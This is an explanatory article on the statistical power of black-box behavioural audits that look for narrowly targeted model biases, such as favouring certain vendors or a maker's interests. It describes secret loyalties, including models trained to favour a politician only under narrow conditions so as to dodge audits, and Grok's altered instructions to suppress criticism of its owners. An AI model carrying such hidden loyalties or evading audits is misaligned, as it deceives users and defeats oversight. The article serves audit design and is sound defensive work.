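# Statistical power limits on behavioral audits for narrowly targeted model misbehavior

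## What an audit for a targeted bias measures

In a behavioral audit, the auditor sends prompts to an AI model, scores the responses and draws conclusions from the scores, without access to the model's weights or training data. Most published audits of language models compare large groups, such as women and men or Black and white job applicants. A targeted bias, which is harder to find, is a one-directional shift in the model's behavior that appears only for a few entities. An entity may be a person, an organisation, a product, a country or a group.

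Such biases are partly a commercial concern, because people increasingly ask language models what to buy. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions to Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models. The American models, Gemini and GPT, markedly favoured American entities, while the DeepSeek models were more balanced. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) warns that such preferences could produce oligopolies in digital markets and shut out new firms.

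Political favouritism has already appeared in a deployed product, xAI's chatbot Grok. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions so that it refused queries that turned up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In their own experiment, Finke and Casper found that models from four of seven AI companies discuss their maker's controversies more favourably than other companies' controversies. They write that ordinary use does not reveal this bias and that detecting it takes a mid- to large-scale statistical test.

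The most serious case is a secret loyalty, a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one actor, the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names hostile states and AI company executives as possible principals. It distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as directives in a published model specification, which are at least exposed to markets and public scrutiny. An auditor who can only ask the model questions measures how outcomes shift when a given name appears. The counts are not enough to determine whether somebody planted the shift or it arose by accident from the training data.

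### From job applications to prompts

The method comes from research on discrimination. Riach and Rich, in *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place*, trace it to Britain, where a 1966 study sent matched professional actors to apply for the same jobs. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke replaced the actors with pairs of written applications, a design called the correspondence study, so that they could hold everything constant except the applicant's apparent origin. The employer can invite both applicants, neither, only the first or only the second. Since hiring is partly random, a single one-sided outcome does not prove discrimination. Riach and Rich therefore subtract one of the one-sided counts from the other and call the difference net discrimination.

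In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, assigning the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names.

Language models make this design easy to run. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas and rewrote each one eight times, once for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight models then rated the candidates. The ratings were moderately higher for women and, in most models, for minority candidates, while other audits of models have found the reverse. Some of that disagreement may come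 from the names used to signal race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. An audit for a targeted bias avoids this problem because the company's name is itself the target rather than a cue for a group.

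The auditor writes a prompt that asks for a decision, inserts the name of the entity under test, and sends it to the model. The auditor then sends the same prompt with the name of a control entity instead. A fixed rule scores both responses, for instance as "shortlisted" or "rejected". One prompt with its scored response is a probe, and two probes that differ only in the name form a probe pair. If the two outcomes differ, the pair is discordant. The auditor counts the discordant pairs that favor the entity under test and those that favor the control.

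The control should be about as well known as the entity under test. An auditor who compares a famous vendor with an invented one will mistake familiarity for favouritism. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between one real skincare brand and nine invented ones whose products differed only in name, and they never recommended an invented brand. The question format also matters. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), asking a model to compare candidates side by side reveals associations that asking about them one at a time largely misses.

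Only discordant pairs, in which the model's two answers differ, give evidence of a bias's direction, and their number alone shows little. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency-room cases, each describing the same patient once as a woman and once as a man, and asked how urgent the case was. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes nearly cancelled out, with 92 disadvantaging the woman for every 100 that disadvantaged the man. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in only 12.0% of pairs, but those changes disadvantaged the woman 2.15 times as often as the man. The net shift was therefore about 4.4 percentage points against women for DeepSeek and less than 2 points against men for Nemotron.

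Some decisions flip even when the names stay the same. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) changed only punctuation or a single synonym in 300 control pairs, and about 5% of the decisions flipped. Across the 11 models they tested, overall flip rates after swaps of names, credentials and framing ranged from 1.1% to 7.7%.

### A running example

Suppose a purchasing department uses a model to screen bids from 200 vendors. The model treats 196 of them alike and favours the other 4 by 10 percentage points. An auditor tests each vendor against a control vendor with the same bid text, and 20% of the probe pairs are discordant. The discordant pairs split 50:50 for a clean vendor and 75:25 for a favoured one.

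| Average result in 100 probe pairs | Clean vendor | Favoured vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome for both names | 80 | 80 |
| Only the tested vendor shortlisted | 10 | 15 |
| Only the control shortlisted | 10 | 5 |
| Net difference | 0 points | 10 points |

The figures are invented but plausible. Discordance of 20% is within the range that Young and Matthews measured (9.9% to 43.8%), though well above what Basu and Chakraborty found. Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study favored one group in 12% of advertisements, and those cases split 71:29. The 10-point shift is easier to detect than the 3.2 points found in the hiring experiment or DeepSeek's triage bias of about 4.4 points. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a smaller kind of shift. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that language models lead to human-level AI by 2035 about 3.2% higher when the post under discussion was tagged with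 the name of its maker, Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such shift toward OpenAI. A design with low power in the 200-vendor example will have even less power to detect biases of these sizes.

### Effect size, false alarms and power

The effect size is the difference in outcome rate between the tested entity and its control, in percentage points. In the example it is 15 minus 5 in every 100 pairs, or 10 points. The figure depends on which prompts the auditor counts. Riach and Rich imagine employers who prefer men to women by two to one among applicants aged 25 and among those aged 50, but who reject both members of a pair far more often when they are 50. Net discrimination is 20% for the younger applicants and 5% for the older ones if every pair is counted, but 25% for both if pairs in which both applicants were rejected are excluded. In a model audit, bids so weak that every vendor fails,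 or so strong that every vendor passes, likewise dilute the effect and use up probes.

Some audits divide the shift by its spread instead of reporting it in points. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate survey respondents, shows that this method gives a large score to a model that moves every respondent by the same tiny amount.

The significance level is the highest false alarm rate a test may have when there is no bias, usually 5%. Suppose 50 probe pairs for one vendor produce 10 discordant pairs. If the model has no bias for or against the vendor, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. A split of 9 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, then has a probability of 2.1%, and a split of 8 to 2 or more extreme has a probability of 10.9%. Each of these probabilities is a p-value, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed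 if there is no bias. At a 5% level, the auditor may report a bias at 9 to 1 but not at 8 to 2.

Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size when the bias exists. For a favoured vendor with a 75:25 split, 10 discordant pairs reach 9 to 1 only 24% of the time. The test therefore finds no bias for about 98 of 100 clean vendors and 76 of 100 favoured ones, so a negative result gives the auditor very little information about whether a vendor is favoured.

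The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect size that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates it for a comparison of two models on the same 198 questions, and the same arithmetic applies to a comparison of one model under two names. The minimum detectable effect is about 12.9 points with one answer per question and about 6.8 with ten. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because an arithmetic error gives one variance as 1/9 instead of the 1/12 that his formula produces.

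Published power figures are worth checking. Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 cases per area of application give them 80% power to detect a flip rate of 10%. Their null hypothesis is a flip rate of at most 5%, and the binomial test they describe needs at least 6 flips in 50 cases to reject it at the 5% significance level. A true flip rate of 10% produces that many flips only 38% of the time. The flip rate must be just above 15% for this design to have 80% power.

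An auditor can also choose between an unpaired and a paired comparison. In an unpaired comparison, the auditor subtracts one name's overall rate from the other's. In a paired comparison, the auditor records which name did better on each prompt, so that differences between easy and hard prompts cancel out. Bertrand and Mullainathan's data allow both. Across all résumés, the gap between 9.65% and 6.45% is about 4.1 standard errors from zero, a standard error being the typical size of a chance fluctuation. When the same résumés are grouped by advertisement, 1,166 employers treated the races equally, 111 favoured white names and 46 favoured African-American ones. That imbalance is about 5.2 standard errors from zero, because pairing removed some of the noise. How much noise it removes depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together. In Miller's example, where two equally variable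 sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance (he prints a third because of the same slip).

### Few entities, few circumstances, a small shift

A bias can be narrow because the shift is small. More probes make a small shift detectable, but the number needed rises quickly. The minimum detectable effect shrinks with the square root of the number of probe pairs, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

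A bias can also be narrow because it affects few entities, in which case detection depends on how the auditor allocates the extra probes. If a model favours 4 of 200 vendors by 10 points each and the other 196 not at all, pooling all 200 gives an average shift of 0.2 points. An auditor who instead tests 10 vendors chosen at random will miss all four favoured vendors 81% of the time, however many probes each of the 10 receives. Testing every vendor avoids this problem, but 1,000 probe pairs allow only 5 per vendor, of which about one will be discordant. The audit also cannot detect a bias toward an entity missing from the auditor's list, whatever the sample size.

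Extra probes help least when the bias appears in few circumstances. An activation condition is whatever must hold, besides the entity's name, for the bias to appear. Suppose the model favours its four vendors only on contracts above a certain value. If one test prompt in 20 meets this condition, the 10-point shift averages out to half a point, and the auditor needs roughly 400 times as many probe pairs to detect it. If no prompt meets the condition, the effect in the data is zero, and adding more of the same prompts will not change that. The auditor then needs different prompts and must guess the condition to write them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a loyalty that is narrow in both respects, favouring one politician and only when the user already holds extreme views that would help that politician if acted upon.

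## How many probes one named entity needs

An audit is easiest when the auditor already suspects one entity, because every probe can go to that entity and its control. The number of probes needed then depends on the effect size, the significance level, the power and how much the outcomes vary by chance.

### Separate samples for the two names

In an unpaired design, the auditor sends n probes with the tested vendor's name and n different probes with the control's, then compares the two shortlisting rates. If a vendor's true rate is p, a single outcome (1 for shortlisted, 0 for rejected) has variance p(1 − p). To get the standard error of the difference between the rates, the auditor adds the two variances, divides by n and takes the square root.

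At a 5% significance level, a difference is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the auditor ran the same audit many times, the observed differences would scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them would exceed a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The test has 80% power when that point sits exactly on the 1.96 threshold, so the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

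n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (effect size)²

Suppose the model shortlists the control 50% of the time and the tested vendor 55% of the time. The variances are 0.25 and 0.2475, and the effect size is 0.05. The formula then gives about 1,560 probes per arm, or 3,120 in total. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and each arm needs about 2,090 probes.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the total number of probes across both arms. An auditor who mistakes that total for a per-arm figure will send twice as many probes as necessary. The formula also subtracts from the effect size any difference the auditor is willing to tolerate. To show that a true 5-point bias exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, the auditor divides by the square of 4 points instead of 5, which raises the required number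 of probes by 56%.

### Matched pairs

In a paired design, the auditor scores each probe pair +1 if the model shortlists only the tested vendor, −1 if it shortlists only the control, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average score is the effect size. The average squared score is the discordance rate, because each discordant pair contributes 1 and every other pair contributes 0. The variance of a score is therefore the discordance rate minus the squared effect size. The squared effect is usually small (0.01 against 0.20 in the vendor example), and leaving it out makes the answer slightly too cautious:

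pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × discordance rate ÷ (effect size)²

At 20% discordance, detecting a 10-point effect takes about 157 pairs, and detecting a 2-point effect takes about 3,900. An effect one-fifth as large therefore requires about 25 times as many pairs.

| Effect size | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | not possible | 78 pairs | 157 | 314 |
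| 5 points | 157 | 314 | 628 | 1,260 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 7,850 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 | 31,400 |

Discordant pairs alone explain these numbers. About 31 of the 157 pairs are discordant, and they split 75:25. At the same discordance rate, a 2-point effect produces a 55:45 split, and distinguishing that from 50:50 takes about 785 discordant pairs. When the formula gives only a few discordant pairs, as in the 78-pair cell, its normal approximation is unreliable and the auditor needs an exact test.

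Two models from Young and Matthews's emergency-room audit show how much the discordance rate affects the number of pairs needed. An auditor would need about 490 pairs to detect DeepSeek-V3.1's 4.4-point shift at 12.0% discordance, but more than 10,000 to detect Nemotron-3-Super's shift of about 1.8 points at 43.8% discordance.

Pairing saves probes because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If the favoured vendor and its control have shortlisting rates of 55% and 45%, an unpaired audit needs about 780 probes to detect the 10-point gap, while a paired audit needs 157 pairs, or 314 probes. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving on 40 comparisons between open-weight models answering the same benchmark questions. The paired design needed fewer questions in every comparison, by a factor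 between 1.33 and 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

Kotawala also tested the paired formula on real data. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he drew 1,000 random subsamples of the size the formula gives. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, detected the gap in 80% to 83% of them. He warns about a shortcut some people use, in which they take a formula that contains the variance of only one arm and multiply its result by one minus the correlation between the arms. For rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 pairs, about half of the 1,028 that the audit needs.

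The auditor does not know the discordance rate before the audit. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026) studied whether compressing a model's weights to 4 bits lowers its benchmark scores. For planning, they assumed that 10% of answers would change, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 with 500. If 5% changed, the minimum with 500 questions would be 2.8 points. The largest drop they saw, 3.2 points, would therefore be detectable with 500 questions at the 5% rate but not at 10%, and they could not calculate the actual rate because they had not kept the individual answers. A pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 20 of 100 pilot pairs are discordant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and detecting a 10-point effect could require anywhere from about 100 to 230 pairs.

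### New prompts or more repeats

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses a price of half a cent per model call for brand audits. At that price, the roughly 7,850 calls needed to detect a 2-point effect cost about $39. Writing 3,900 different realistic bids is much harder than paying for the calls, so auditors are tempted to write a few and send each one many times.

Ten answers to one bid are not independent, because they share whatever is peculiar about that bid. The design effect measures the loss:

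design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here m is the number of repeats per prompt, and the intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in pair scores that lies between prompts rather than between repeats of the same prompt. Suppose the auditor writes 16 bids and sends each as ten probe pairs (m = 10). Although the 160 pairs look like enough to detect a 10-point effect, they are worth only about 29 independent pairs if the intraclass correlation is 0.5, because the design effect is then 5.5. No number of repeats of the same 16 bids would raise that figure above 32.

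Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when m is large. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, has 8,387 bias scores from 63 test items, or about 133 per item. The intraclass correlation is only 0.066, but the design effect is close to 10, so the scores are equivalent to roughly 870 independent ones.

Different prompts can also resemble one another. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark by their 14 subjects. The grouping mattered little for most neighbouring pairs among the top ten models, with a median design effect of 1.88. But the 6.6-point gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models came mainly from particular subjects, and the design effect was 31.5. Establishing that gap therefore required 13,621 questions instead of 432, which is more than the benchmark contains. An auditor whose thousand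 bids come from a dozen templates may have the same problem.

For a fixed number of calls, new prompts are never worse than repeats. Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are expensive to write. Minimising the variance for a given budget gives a simple rule:

repeats per prompt = √[(cost of writing a prompt ÷ cost of one more pair) × (1 − intraclass correlation) ÷ intraclass correlation]

If writing a bid costs as much as running 25 probe pairs, the best number of repeats per bid is 10 when the intraclass correlation is 0.2 and 5 when it is 0.5.

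Benchmark measurements suggest that the correlation is often low. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons between models, the noise from varying answers was usually larger. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, its standard error was typically more than twice as large, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation below 0.2. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem requires a gap of 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

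Even when the correlation is low, a handful of prompts can miss a bias. If only one bid in 20 triggers the bias, a set of 16 bids has a 44% chance of including none that do, and repeating the same bids does not change that chance.

How many prompts to write also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between questions separately from the variation within each question. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, evaluators often don't specify whether a score describes a fixed set of questions or all similar questions. Repeated runs of these 16 bids are enough for a claim about them alone, but the auditor needs more bids to make a claim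 about how the model screens bids in general.

The summary also compares two tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied less between questions. Extra questions would therefore improve precision more on the table problems, while extra repeats of each question would improve it more on the logical fallacies.

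### When another model scores the answers

If the model must answer "shortlisted" or "rejected", a simple text match can score the response. Free-text answers, such as a paragraph assessing a vendor, usually need a judge, which is often another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by its sensitivity, the share of truly favourable responses that it labels favourable, and its specificity, the share of unfavourable ones that it labels unfavourable. The rate that the auditor sees is then:

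judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

When the auditor subtracts the control's rate from the tested vendor's, the judge's false positive rate cancels, and the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which would make a 10-point bias look like a 6-point bias.

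The judge's mistakes also make some pairs look discordant when the model treated both names alike. In the vendor example, if the responses are favourable to both names in half of those pairs and the judge errs independently on each response, discordance rises from 20% to 37%. Together, the smaller effect and the extra discordance raise the number of pairs needed from 157 to about 810. With a much better judge, right 95% of the time on both kinds of response, the audit still needs about 250 pairs.

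Lee and colleagues correct the rates using a human-labelled sample. The correction restores the effect size on average, but it increases the standard error by the same factor, so it does not recover the lost power. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates can only add noise.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes from the small model Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Even the stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Randomising the order turns this position bias into noise that favours neither vendor.

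Extra probes cannot correct the error from a judge that treats the two names differently. Suppose the model is unbiased and half of its responses about each vendor are favourable, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 for the tested vendor and 0.75 for the control. The audit will show a false 2.5-point bias, and a larger sample will only make it look more certain. Replacing both names with a neutral placeholder before the judge reads the responses removes most of this risk.

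### How much power existing tests have

Language researchers long neglected power calculations. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated minimum detectable effects for the test sets in GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks. The paraphrase test MRPC, with 1,725 items, could reliably detect improvements of 1.62 points or more, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 0.63 points. They estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power. Human rating studies were no better, since the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, typically had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

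Six years later, Kotawala found the same weakness in rankings of language models. Of the 40 comparisons in his first leaderboard, 11 had too few questions to detect the observed gap with 80% power. These included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5. On MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to detect reliably with the number of questions available, rising to 6 after he accounted for the grouping of questions by subject.

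Audits for bias often look for effects in this range. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 52 biases that models do not mention when they explain their decisions. They average 3.4 points and range from 1.5 to 6.0. At 20% discordance, an auditor would need about 1,360 pairs to confirm a bias of average size and about 7,000 to confirm the smallest. For 17 of the 52, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Some of those intervals may be too wide, because they come from a method for independent samples that ignores the pairing.

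Audits that repeat a few prompts can be far weaker. Several published brand audits sent each prompt five times. Żatuchin simulated the narrowest version of this design, in which the auditor sends one model two versions of a prompt, five times each, and counts the brands in the answers. He measured the effect as the probability that an answer to one version names more brands than an answer to the other, minus the probability that it names fewer. A standard rank test had only 15% to 19% power to detect a difference of 47 percentage points, which is large by the usual convention. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs per version for that difference and 30 or more for a difference of 33 points.

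The simulations use assumed distributions, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells such audits. He has withdrawn an earlier version's fixed recommendations for the number of runs because they rested on synthetic data. He now recommends using a pilot to choose the number, with a rule designed to separate one prompt's average from another's rather than to detect a bias. In his data from 250 questions, five runs were ample for telling the questions apart but gave very little power to compare two versions of one question.

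### Significant results below the minimum detectable effect

An observed effect can be smaller than the minimum detectable effect and still be significant, as MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains. An observed effect is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is a true effect of about 2.80 standard errors, which leaves a margin for audits in which chance makes the observed effect smaller than the true one. An observed effect about 70% as large as the minimum is therefore significant. In the vendor audit with 157 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 10 points, but any observed difference above 7 points is significant.

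Such a result is valid evidence against the hypothesis of no bias, but the size of the measured effect is unreliable. If the model's true bias toward a vendor is 4 points, the 157-pair audit has about 20% power. When it finds a significant bias in the right direction, the observed effect is at least 7 points, so the auditor overstates the bias by 75% or more. Card and colleagues warn that small samples exaggerate effects in this way and can even produce significant results in the wrong direction. Repeating the audit with fresh prompts gives a fairer estimate.

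Borderline results can also depend on the choice of test. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on a benchmark of 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the normal approximation and 0.054 with an exact test. The benchmark had about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

An effect of the same size can be significant in one part of an audit and not in another. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power, has 576 prompts in its main condition and 192 in its control condition. Because the control condition has a third as many prompts, an effect there must be about 1.7 times as large to reach significance. An auditor who wants to claim that the effect differs between the two conditions therefore has to test that difference directly.

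## Why exact tests lose power in small samples

The sample size formulas assume that an observed difference follows a normal curve, but audits produce whole numbers, such as nine discordant pairs for the tested vendor and one for the control. This hardly matters with hundreds of discordant pairs, but it matters with 10 or 20, which is often all an auditor has for each entity. An exact test computes its p-value from the true distribution of the counts, so its false alarm rate never exceeds the significance level. In small samples, however, the rate is often far below that level, which reduces power.

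### From counts to p-values

The exact McNemar test is a sign test on the n discordant pairs, which an unbiased model splits like coin tosses. The auditor adds up the probabilities of the observed split and of every more lopsided split in the same direction, then doubles the sum to cover both directions. If k is the smaller of the two counts and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n:

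two-sided p-value = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] ÷ 2ⁿ

With ten discordant pairs, an exact test can produce only six p-values: 0.002, 0.021, 0.109, 0.344, 0.754 and 1. Because no p-value falls between 0.021 and 0.109, a test at the 5% level has an actual false alarm rate of 2.1%. *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test* (Yates, 1934) uses ten coin tosses to show how inaccurate the normal approximation can be. The probability of eight or more heads is 5.5%, but the approximation gives 2.9%.

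The same paper sets out what became known as Fisher's exact test, which Yates developed at Fisher's suggestion. It applies when the two names have separate samples instead of matched pairs. Suppose the model shortlists the tested vendor in 8 of 10 probes and the control in 3 of 10. The auditor holds the total fixed at 11 shortlistings and calculates how they would be distributed across the 20 probes if the name made no difference. There are 167,960 equally likely ways to choose which 11 probes succeed, and 5,860 of them (3.5%) give the tested vendor 8 or more, so the two-sided p-value is 7.0%. The next more lopsided result, 9 against 2, has a p-value of 0.5%. With 11 shortlistings in total, a test at the 5% level therefore raises a false alarm only 0.5% of the time.

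### The smallest p-value a test can reach

The exact test gives its smallest two-sided p-value, 2^(1 − n), when all n discordant pairs favour the same name. With five discordant pairs, that minimum is 0.0625, so the test cannot reach 0.05 even if the model favours the vendor every time. With six, it is 0.031. At 20% discordance, an auditor needs about 30 probe pairs on average to get six discordant ones. The audit that spreads 1,000 pairs over 200 vendors has only 5 pairs per vendor, so it cannot report a significant bias for any of them, however large the bias is.

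The smallest p-value an exact test can produce becomes a bigger obstacle when an audit tests many entities. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 200 vendors at or below 5%, the Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each vendor at 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. The smallest possible p-value is 0.00049 with 12 discordant pairs and 0.00024 with 13. The auditor therefore needs at least 13 discordant pairs per vendor, or about 65 probe pairs if 20% are discordant. With exactly 13, all must point the same way, which happens only 2.4% of the time for a vendor that the model favours 75:25.

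Fisher's test also has a smallest possible p-value, which depends on how often the model shortlists anyone. *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* (2014) gives the one-sided minimum as C(n, x) ÷ C(N, x), where n of the N probes carry the tested name and x probes in total end in a shortlisting, provided that n is at most half of N and x is at most n. With 50 probes per name and 5 shortlistings in total, the two-sided minimum is 5.6%, so those 100 probes cannot show a bias at the 5% level. A sixth shortlisting lowers the minimum to 2.7%.

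### Why more pairs can mean less power

Above the floor, power does not rise steadily. The table shows the power of the exact McNemar test at the 5% level for a vendor that the model favours 75:25.

| Discordant pairs | Least lopsided significant split | True false alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 13:4 | 4.9% | 57% |
| 18 | 14:4 | 3.1% | 52% |
| 19 | 15:4 | 1.9% | 47% |
| 20 | 15:5 | 4.1% | 62% |
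| 30 | 21:9 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 31 | 22:9 | 2.9% | 77% |
| 32 | 23:9 | 2.0% | 74% |
| 33 | 23:10 | 3.5% | 82% |
| 34 | 24:10 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 35 | 24:11 | 4.1% | 86% |

With 17 discordant pairs, the auditor can report a bias if they split 13:4. With 18, a 13:5 split has a p-value of 9.6%, so the auditor needs 14:4, and power drops from 57% to 52% despite the extra data. Power drops again at 19 and recovers at 20, when the auditor can report a bias despite five pairs in the other direction, so a graph of power against the number of discordant pairs has a sawtooth shape.

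### Choosing the number of pairs

An auditor can plan around the sawtooth by sending probe pairs until a chosen number of discordant pairs has accumulated. The p-value stays valid because the decision to stop depends on how many pairs are discordant, not on which name they favour. The auditor can then choose a number where power peaks, such as 17, 20 or 30, and avoid 19 or 32. Thirty is the smallest number that gives 80% power against a 75:25 split, and if 20% of pairs are discordant, reaching it takes about 150 probe pairs on average.

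An auditor who fixes the total number of pairs in advance cannot choose a number of discordant pairs at which power peaks, because that number varies by chance. In the audit with 157 pairs, it will usually be between 21 and 41. Averaged over the possible counts, the exact test has about 77% power to detect the 10-point bias, compared with 80% under the normal formula. For a single entity, reaching 80% would take only a modest increase, to about 170 pairs in total.

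*Qistas*, a protocol for testing how language models treat Iraq's social, religious and regional groups, shows how much smaller audits can detect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and have not yet run them on any model. One part consists of pairs of ordinary requests that differ only in the group they mention, and an exact McNemar test checks whether the model refuses one group's requests more often. Their power table gives the least lopsided true split that the test detects with 80% power:

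| Discordant pairs | Split detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 |
| 9 | 91:9 |
| 12 | 87:13 |
| 15 | 84:16 |
| 20 | 80:20 |
| 25 | 77:23 |

The researchers had planned 30 pairs for this part. If 30% of pairs are discordant, that leaves 9 discordant pairs, enough to detect an effect only if nearly all of them go the same way. They therefore raised the number to 50, which gives 15 discordant pairs and lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 25 percentage points to about 20. They acknowledge that the larger design is still weak. Detecting a 75:25 split takes about 30 discordant pairs, so 60% of the 50 pairs would have to be discordant.

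The table is also slightly optimistic, because all six rows happen to be peaks of the sawtooth. With 16 discordant pairs, the detectable split goes back to about 85:15, and with 19 it is still about 83:17.

Another part of *Qistas* loses data in a similar way. It asks 60 ambiguous questions about two people from different groups, and the correct answer is always that the information is insufficient. Only answers that name a person can reveal a stereotype. If a model names someone every time, the test can detect bias when the model picks the stereotyped person at least 66% of the time. If the model names someone in only a third of its answers, the threshold rises to 80% of those answers.

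Auditors have particular reason to distrust the normal formula when it gives a small sample size. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) studied a different kind of audit, which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training. They trained small language models further on half of a text collection, so they knew which passages each model had seen. They used the formula to calculate how many passages an audit would need for 80% power if the model had seen a fifth of them. The formula gave between 14 and 72 passages for the nine combinations of model and text that passed their validity checks, but the actual power at those sample sizes ranged from 1% to 74%.

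The 1% came from a case in which the chosen score stopped working on new passages, which no sample size formula could have predicted. In the other eight cases, power ranged from 61% to 74%, and the formula gave samples only 54% to 86% as large as needed. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation breaks down at such small sizes and that their permutation test, a kind of exact test, is conservative, but they did not separate the two causes. Their scores are also continuous, unlike the yes-or-no outcomes of a vendor audit. Kotawala's subsamples, which he sized for gaps of 6 to 10 points, reached the target power, so the formula seems to be inaccurate mainly when it gives a small sample size.

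An alternative is to simulate the test that the auditor will run. The procedure draws artificial audits of increasing size from one half of the pilot data, runs the test on each, and looks for the smallest size with 80% power. It then checks that size on the other half, increasing it by half or doubling it if necessary. The resulting samples gave 78.5% to 92% power in eight cases, with a median of 36% more passages than needed. In the ninth case, where the score had stopped working, the procedure recommended no sample size.

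For matched pairs with yes-or-no outcomes, a short program can calculate power without simulation by adding up the probabilities of all significant results under an assumed discordance rate and effect size.

### Mid-p values

Several methods are designed to recover the significance level that exact tests leave unused. The simplest is the mid-p value, which counts half the probability of the observed result and the full probability of more extreme ones. For the McNemar test, the auditor subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. If 8 discordant pairs split 7:1, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. The smallest possible p-value also halves, so five discordant pairs can reach significance at the 5% level.

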